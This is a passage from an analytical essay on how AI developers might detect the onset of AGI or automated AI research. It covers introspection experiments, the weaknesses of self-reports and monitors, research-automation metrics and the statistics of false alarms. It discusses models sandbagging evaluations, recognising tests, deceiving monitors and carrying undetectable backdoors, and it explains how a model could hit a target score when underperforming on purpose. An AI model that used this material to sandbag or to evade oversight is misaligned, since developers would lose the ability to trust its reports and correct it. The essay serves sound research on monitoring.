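In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such monitoring more directly. Working at Anthropic in 2025, he changed a model's internal state and checked whether the model reported the change. He recorded a Claude model's activations just before it responded to a request to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts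 into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. None of the Claude models in public use reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although that result is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain its success.

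However, the model knew what to look for. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A model would have to warn of a new ability under conditions more like these, because nobody could tell it in advance what the change would be.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are monitoring their internal states. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two open models in which Lindsey's result had roughly replicated, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models also failed to distinguish the prompts from real injections when "manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers. They may be detecting only that something is odd.

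Other results suggest that models have some ability to introspect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remained after its controls. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which the effect persisted even though the researchers removed the injected pattern before asking about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that, before they answer, models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to report it. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

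Even a detector of general oddness could be useful in an alarm if someone investigated each report. A larger problem is that a model may not detect anything odd about a new ability. An injected pattern stands out because it doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. But training changes the weights, so the new activations become normal, and the model has no record of its old ones to compare them with. None of these experiments tested whether a model could detect that it had learned something.

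### A sensor that changes with what it measures

Suppose a developer asks every checkpoint the same question about its abilities. If the answer changes, the checkpoint may have gained an ability, or training may have changed how it answers such questions. The developer can't tell which happened from self-reports alone, because the same weights produce both the ability and the report.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection experiment on versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and found that how often the model reported an injection varied considerably between versions.

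| Version | Reports when there was an injection | Reports when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported injections about equally often whether or not there had been one, so its reports carried no information. The assistant's reports were reliable but rare. The researchers produced the last version by removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, and it then reported nearly six times as many of the real injections. A similar rise between two checkpoints would look to a developer as though much more was changing inside the model, when only the threshold for reporting had changed.

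Training for an unrelated purpose could have this effect. In OLMo, another open model, false reports disappeared only after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Leaving any one subject out of that training still produced a model that could tell whether an injection had occurred. A developer trying only to make a model more helpful might therefore accidentally change how readily it raises an alarm.

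Training the model to report more accurately runs into the same problem. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded kind of behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models before training. For example, a model that solves 40% of a set of tasks might learn to report 40%, while the training raises its true rate to 45%. Repeating the process might make the two figures converge if each round changed the model less than the last. But the gains in accuracy did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour, so the training would help little with an ability that nobody had recorded.

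### Frozen and separately trained monitors

One remedy is to keep an earlier model frozen and use it to assess each new checkpoint. Because its standards stay fixed, any change in its verdict on the same set of tasks must come from the new model's work. This method loses any information that only the new model has about itself, but current models seem to have very little of it. Blandfort and Pawar found that, across all nine evaluations, a model's predictions about itself correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

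More seriously, a frozen monitor falls further behind the model with every checkpoint. It may not recognise a good research plan if it could not have produced one, and it might mark an original proof as nonsense. This matters less where somebody can check the result mechanically, for example by running code against its tests. If the monitor reads activations, updates to the model can also make its readings unreliable, as Duan found with probes.

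The other remedy is a separately trained monitor, which the developer can update to keep up with the model. Blandfort and Pawar showed Claude Sonnet 4 a record of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict what that model would do in new conditions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the results, against 0.19 when the models predicted their own behaviour from the same records. Neither method was accurate enough to rely on alone.

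This monitor depends on a record of past behaviour, so, like work logs, it lags behind new abilities. Updating it also brings back the original problem, since a change in its verdict could come from either the monitor or the model being monitored. A developer could reduce the confusion by running the old and new monitors together on the same checkpoints for a while, as laboratories do when they replace an instrument. But if both monitors learned from similar text, they might share outdated assumptions about what AI can do.

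### Tests that the model recognises

A model with accurate self-knowledge might still misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. The models understated their harmful behaviour and overstated how well they would do in academic subjects. Planning a cyberattack is both impressive and harmful, so it is hard to predict whether a model would overstate or understate that ability. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this bias, but the answers can't show what is new about one model.

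A model's answers may also depend on *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, its results no longer show how it would behave elsewhere. The rise is also another case of the changing sensor, since two checkpoints can treat the same test as different situations.

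Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, would do the most damage to an alarm, because it would make a capable model look weaker. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence currently makes it hard for a model to sandbag precisely. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, expects to solve all of them, and aims for a score of 50. It gets 50 wrong on purpose and tries the other 50, but solves only 40 of those. They think such undershooting would be large enough to detect. Testers would still need some idea of what the model could score if it tried, perhaps from an earlier checkpoint.

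That protection would weaken as models became better at predicting their own success. This ability would make an honest model's warning more accurate, but it would also let a dishonest model hit its target score. It is therefore useful in an alarm only if developers have separate evidence that the model reports honestly.

### Yampolskiy's argument that monitoring is impossible

Some of these problems might yield to better methods. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no method could be good enough. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show. In symbols, a monitor is a function

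*M*(*A*): *I* → *P*(*U*),

where *A* is the AI system, *I* is the set of possible inputs, *U* is the set of potential advanced capabilities, and *P*(*U*) is the set of all combinations of them. Ten capabilities have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Yampolskiy takes this as a sign of how hard monitoring is, but a monitor could cover all 1,024 by making ten yes-or-no predictions. The difficulty has to come from the capabilities themselves.

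Yampolskiy's first premise is that capabilities emerge unexpectedly. He argues that developers can discover only the capabilities they test for, and that emergent properties cannot, by definition, be detected beforehand. The point about testing is strong, but he assumes what he needs to prove when he defines emergence this way. Howe's small models showed a measurable precursor before they could copy repeated text, so at least one ability that appears abruptly in behaviour can be forecast.

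Yampolskiy also appeals to *computational irreducibility*, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to predict the behaviour of some complex systems is to run every step. If advanced AI is such a system, no monitor could predict everything it will do. But a warning requires much less. Forecasters can warn a town about a storm without calculating the path of every molecule of air.

Another premise is that a more advanced agent can monitor a less advanced one but not the reverse. This would be a reason to doubt frozen monitors and, eventually, human ones. The premise is more convincing for a monitor that has to understand a system's plans than for one that checks results, because a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can see who won. Yampolskiy also notes that developers who build a monitor more capable than the system it watches will need some way to monitor the monitor.

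He also argues that a system might cooperate until it is powerful enough to turn against its operators, and might behave differently when it detects that people are watching. Evaluation awareness makes this more than a theoretical worry. But the premise shows only that a system could deceive its monitor, not that every system will or that every attempt would succeed.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved mathematically that someone who trains a classifier can plant a hidden backdoor, a secret way to change its decisions, and that in some cases no efficient method can find it, even with full access to the code. This means no efficient monitor can find everything in every model. However, the proof concerns backdoors planted on purpose, and an ability that develops in ordinary training might be much easier to find.

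AI systems can act faster than people can react, and they can learn new skills after release. These are good reasons to automate monitoring and to continue it after training ends, but they do not show that such monitoring must fail.

Together, the premises support the claim in Yampolskiy's abstract that there are some capabilities nobody can reliably foresee. They do not show that this is true of all capabilities, or of general intelligence in particular. He concedes that developers may be able to predict specific capabilities, and he recommends keeping full logs of a system's history, having AI systems monitor one another, and searching broadly for new abilities. These measures would have little point if monitoring never worked.

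He also concludes that monitoring cannot guarantee the safety of a large training run. That follows if monitoring is at all imperfect, and the evidence on self-reports suggests that it is. How much the imperfection matters depends on how often the event occurs and how bad a miss would be. A monitor that catches 90% of fraudulent payments is useful because a bank sees thousands of them and can absorb the losses from the rest. There may be only one onset of AGI to detect, and a monitor with the same sensitivity would have a one-in-ten chance of missing it.

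## Measures of AI research automation as a warning

A developer that can't rely on a model's account of its own abilities can still measure how much work the model does. Many researchers would particularly watch its work on the research that produces the next AI systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They invited 182 people, and those already worried about the subject may have been more likely to accept, so the result doesn't show what the whole field thinks.

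Automation of AI research is easier to observe than AGI because it leaves behind code, experiments and computing bills, which can be counted without defining general intelligence. It may also come before AGI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect companies to automate AI research before most other work because it is largely digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

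Automated research could also shorten the notice that every other alarm gives. If the last two of ten faculties would take a year to develop at today's pace, an alarm set at eight faculties would give a year's notice, but only about five weeks if research ran ten times faster.

### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They would call it an intelligence explosion if the loop compressed years of AI progress into months or less.

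By one estimate, OpenAI could run enough expert-level AI systems to do the work of 20 million researchers. The figure comes from dividing the roughly 10¹³ tokens that OpenAI has the computing power to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on a task that takes a researcher one working day. The estimate allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, and assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

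More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because they duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries run out. Chan, Winter and colleagues represent this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The *returns to research effort* are *r* = λ/β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, stays the same if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

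The table shows what this means if β is 1 (close to the average estimate) and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 11 days |

Chan, Winter and colleagues take their values of *r* from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. At the average of the central estimates, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

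The true value could be lower, because the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. The equation also omits other limits. Experiments need computing power, and if they need more of it as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not sustain an explosion. Large training runs can also take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are available.

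The condition *r* > 1 applies only after full automation. While people still do part of the work, *E* grows more slowly than *A*, which weakens the loop. So a high *r* is not a warning by itself, and an alarm has to track how close research is to full automation and how fast AI is improving.

Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to collect both kinds of data to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they concede that defining one precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work. Their own model shows the difficulty, since with the average estimates the first doubling raises the rate of progress by only 31%, which is small compared with the errors in current measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

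### What a laboratory could count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Some track how much research AI does, and others track how fast AI improves or whether people can still oversee the work.

| Metric | What it records | How it could mislead | Can a company collect it passively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as reproducing a paper | Real research is messier, and test answers leak into training data | No |
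| 2. Human and AI comparisons | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | The gap depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are | No |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | A model told to cheat may behave unlike one that chooses to | No |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Sabotage, cheating and similar conduct in tests | The model may recognise the test | No |
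| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | The cause may be better data or larger training runs | Partly, from existing runs and scores |
| 6. Staff views | Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them | People misjudge their own productivity | Yes, by survey |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it to protect their reputation | Yes, by survey |
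| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Time is not output, and priorities change | Yes, if staff accept tracking software |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-produced work, and when people found them | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI errors | Yes, but people must examine samples |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | A system may hide them | Yes, from logs |
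| 11. Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread of their output | AI can make people more valuable, so hiring may rise | Yes, from staff records |
| 12. Use of computing power | Amounts that go to training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Customer demand changes the proportions | Yes |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it | Yes, from accounts |
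| 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Actual practice may differ from the rules | Yes |

The metrics a company can collect passively mostly record automation that has already happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that once these metrics look worrying, there may be little time left to act. Research evaluations can give earlier warning, but their scores are hard to convert into forecasts of how much research a company will automate.

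Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests sorting a laboratory's records of AI use by task, such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. A rise in AI use for deciding which experiments to run would be more informative than a rise in its use for coding, because choosing a research direction is one of the jobs people might still do after AI had taken over the coding.

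Simple counts of code are less useful. In a discussion of Anthropic's forecasts, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

Measuring productivity directly is difficult too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial of how AI affects software developers, but its data were missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate was probably too low. Surveys may overestimate the effect. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, but METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

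### The readings in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, reports that the share of the company's AI research that its model Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, according to the definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude at least "collaborates" in over 90% of the research.

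Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If a newer model rated the August work, part of the rise could come from that model giving similar work higher ratings. Anthropic could check this by having the same model version rate both months.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

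Neither company's figures show whether AI progress has sped up. To find out, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. In November 2026 they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times and, with a lot of uncertainty, attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI.

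The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

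The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other tasks. Outsiders also can't verify the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

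Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even an accurate estimate would be hard to convert into a rate of progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and puts the equivalent figure in another group's forecasting model at around eight. Anthropic had implied that it would take about forty. A 12-fold gain could therefore mean that progress had more than doubled or that it was far from doubling.

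The public learned the size of the change about a year after it began. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). That April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A new training method can therefore produce the same signal as automated research. METR had the advantage of seeing unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic estimate that left out the newest of these models put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

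None of this shows that the loop can sustain itself. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite this work in concluding that productivity gains had not yet reached the necessary threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. METR ruled out *faster* growth in computation as the cause of the speed-up, but computation was still growing, and nobody has observed what would happen if that growth stopped.

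### The lead time from METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that might warn of automated research before it happens. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Four of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed proposed watching this kind of measure as it rose from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more.

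According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach it (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). METR estimated in January that the doubling time was 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

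| Doubling time | From 16 hours | If the true horizon was 32 hours | At 80% success, from 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 9.5 months | 29 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 15 months | 46 months |

These periods start in March 2026, when METR tested the model. From 16 hours, the horizon would reach a month in about January 2027, the spring of 2027 or January 2028. Eight months of the lead time had passed by the time METR published its report on Anthropic in November.

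The 16-hour figure is uncertain because METR has too few tasks that long. METR warned on its May 2026 time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the true horizon could have been much longer than the reported "at least 16 hours". Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, and that the latest readings are especially noisy. On the fastest trend, models would have passed 40 hours in July 2026, but METR could not have measured this reliably with its tasks.

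The doubling time is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, notes that METR first suggested a faster trend from only six data points, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day estimate may be slightly too short.

The last column of the table uses a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the best model completed tasks of 1 hour and 10 minutes at that rate. A working month is 7.2 doublings from there, which roughly doubles the lead time. The right success rate for an alarm depends on how easily someone can check the work. A laboratory doesn't need 80% reliability if it can run a task ten times and keep the one good result, but it may need more if it has to trust a single month-long project.

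Even a reliable horizon of one month would not show that AI could do all AI research, let alone that it was generally intelligent. METR's tasks have clear goals, but researchers also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. The table therefore estimates the time until AI reaches that horizon, and nobody knows how much longer full automation of AI research would take.

### Where to set the trigger

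In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest several triggers for reconsidering plans, including AI systems having "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research.

Whether that has happened depends on what people count. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, and by August it was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the research. Both figures are well past the 50% trigger, but Claude led only 26% of the research. A straight line through Anthropic's two readings for research that Claude leads reaches 50% in about January 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches it in about October 2026, but two readings are too few to tell which projection is right.

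A simple calculation converts these percentages into a possible speedup. If AI instantly does a share *s* of a fixed set of research tasks, and people do the rest one after another at their old pace, research becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

| Share of research that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

By this calculation, RAND's trigger would correspond to a doubling of speed at most, which seems a reasonable point for reconsidering plans. But the danger rises fastest near the end of the scale, where going from 90% to 99% multiplies the possible speed by ten. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly note that when research is waiting on a single human task, such as setting the overall direction, automating that task might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. An alarm should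 therefore also track which tasks still need people and how long those tasks take.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed values at which their published measurements would trigger limits. A company could report that Claude led 26%, 50% or 90% of its research without having committed to do anything differently.

The companies' safety policies contain thresholds for automated research, but they use other measures. Anthropic's policy, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote it, sets one threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's refers to the effect of giving every researcher a highly capable engineering assistant. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that any such threshold could work, because making it more concrete would make it less relevant to the risk of an intelligence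 explosion.

Anthropic's threshold has already caused a dispute. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the same document, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible overall, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

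After METR published its own assessment in November, its employee Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood. METR had compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to progress between 2018 and 2024. If progress was slower in that earlier period, as Epoch AI's index suggests for the years just before 2024, the current pace would be further past the threshold.

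## How often an alarm would be false

Reasonable analyses of METR's data on Anthropic give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so an alarm set at two times might sound only because of which analysis was chosen. Any alarm that relies on noisy measurements will sometimes sound when it shouldn't, and if the event is rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

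The share of alarms that are true is called the *positive predictive value*. It depends on three quantities:

- the *sensitivity*, *s*, which is the share of real events for which the alarm sounds;
- the *false-positive rate*, *f*, which is the share of uneventful checks that set it off;
- the *base rate*, *b*, which is how often the event occurs among the occasions checked.

In *N* checks there are *Nb* real events, which produce *Nbs* true alarms, and *N*(1 − *b*) uneventful checks, which produce *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels *N*:

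positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a laboratory checks its newest model 1,000 times, and one of those checks comes just before a real onset of AGI. Suppose also that the alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be very good for a medical test. On average, the check before the onset produces 0.9 true alarms and the other 999 checks produce about 10 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are true (0.9/(0.9 + 9.99)).

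Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly help, since even if it never missed an onset, only 9% of its alarms would be true. For an alarm to have even odds of being true, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.09% (0.9/999), or one false alarm in roughly 1,100 uneventful checks.

The table shows the share of alarms that are true for other base rates, with sensitivity still at 90%.

| False-positive rate | Onset at 1 check in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
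|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

Nobody knows which column applies to AGI. When an alarm with a 1% false-positive rate sounds, someone who expects AGI soon could reasonably give it a 48% chance of being true, while someone who expects AGI much later would give it less than 1%. Past forecasts can't show which of them is right because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone against.

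They also recommend monitoring AI much more often than once a year, in case progress is fast. More frequent checks would catch a change sooner but produce more false alarms. If the false-positive rate stays at 1% per check, daily checks would produce a false alarm about every 100 days, and hourly checks about every four days. If the onset comes at the last of the 1,000 checks, the first alarm would almost certainly be false, because the chance of getting through the previous 999 without a false alarm is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or less than one in 20,000.

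A warning sign that lasted longer would improve these figures without a better detector. If Howe's ratio held and a precursor appeared 16 days before onset, 16 of 1,000 daily checks would fall within the warning period, producing about 14 true alarms against 10 false ones. But all 14 would concern the same event, and the laboratory would have had to deal with most of the false alarms before the first true one.

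These calculations also assume that the false-positive rate stays fixed. If it rose to 15%, as it did in the worst model update that Shire and Kim tested, the 1,000 checks would produce about 150 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms would be true.

### What it would take to measure the error rates

A laboratory would need a lot of data to show that its alarm had a false-positive rate as low as 0.09%. Suppose it runs *n* independent checks on models known not to be AGI, and the alarm stays silent every time. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

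(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To bring 3/*n* down to 0.09%, the laboratory needs about 3,300 checks without a false alarm, which would take nine years at one a day. A single false alarm during that time would raise the requirement to about 5,300 checks.

The checks also have to be independent, and neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are not. If the correlation between consecutive checks were 0.9 and faded steadily with distance, 19 checks would carry roughly as much information as one independent check. The laboratory would then need over 60,000 checks. It could collect independent cases faster by testing many different models, but an alarm may behave differently on each one.

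Someone also has to confirm that the models checked were not AGI. Most researchers would accept this for any model from 2023, but some people claimed that year that AGI had already arrived. If they were right, an alarm that did not go off for those models failed to detect AGI.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because measuring it requires real onsets. None are on record, so the data fit any sensitivity from 0% to 100% equally well, and the 90% in the example is an assumption. At 95% confidence, catching the first onset would show only that the alarm's sensitivity is at least about 5%. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the alarm would have to catch 29 onsets in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

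Howe could do this for a single skill because he could train as many small models as he needed. His 30 hits out of 30 are just enough to support a sensitivity of 90%, but his 15 clean cases without a false alarm are consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 18%. The same alarm failed in his artificial language, so even a carefully tested alarm's error rate can apply only to the conditions of the test.

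### Adding a second test

A laboratory could reduce false alarms by running a different test after each initial alarm. Suppose the second test also has a sensitivity of 90%, and a false-positive rate of 5%. It would reduce the 10 false alarms to about 0.5 and the 0.9 true alarms to 0.81. The share of confirmed alarms that are true would then be 0.81/(0.81 + 0.5), or about 62%.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarms in 1,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
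|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Both tests must agree | 81% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Either test is enough | 99% | 59 | 2% |

Requiring both tests to agree makes an alarm more credible but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%, so the chance of missing the onset rises from 10% to 19%. Letting either test raise the alarm cuts that chance to 1% but produces 59 false alarms.

All of these figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, but two tests of general intelligence could easily share a mistake. If the questions for both had leaked into the training data, a model might pass both without the ability they are meant to measure. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always produces a false alarm on the second test too. Then about 5.2 false alarms remain instead of 0.5, and only 13% of the confirmed alarms are true. If the second test always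 gives the same answer as the first, that share falls to 8%, the same as with one test, and the laboratory is more confident without good reason. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary checks doesn't reveal this problem. The laboratory needs to know how often the second test is wrong about models that have already caused a false alarm on the first.

If the tests also miss the same onsets, requiring both to agree keeps sensitivity at 90% instead of lowering it to 81%. But accepting an alarm from either test also gives 90%, so that rule loses its advantage. Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because a model that recognised both tests could lower the sensitivity of each. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than trusting one measure. That is sensible if the signals can fail for different reasons, such as a test score and a record of completed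 work. Rerunning the same benchmark would remove some random noise, but it would not detect leaked questions.

### Public claims that AGI had arrived

People have warned about powerful AI for a long time. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) goes back to 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Claims that AGI, or something like it, already exists are more recent:

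- June 2022: Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and leaked transcripts of its conversations. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reports that Google called the claim baseless and that prominent AI researchers almost unanimously rejected it. Google soon dismissed him, according to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic* (2022).
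- March 2023: Microsoft researchers argued in a 154-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, recalls that critics accused them of commercial hype. Even Sam Altman, whose company had built the model, called it "still flawed, still limited".
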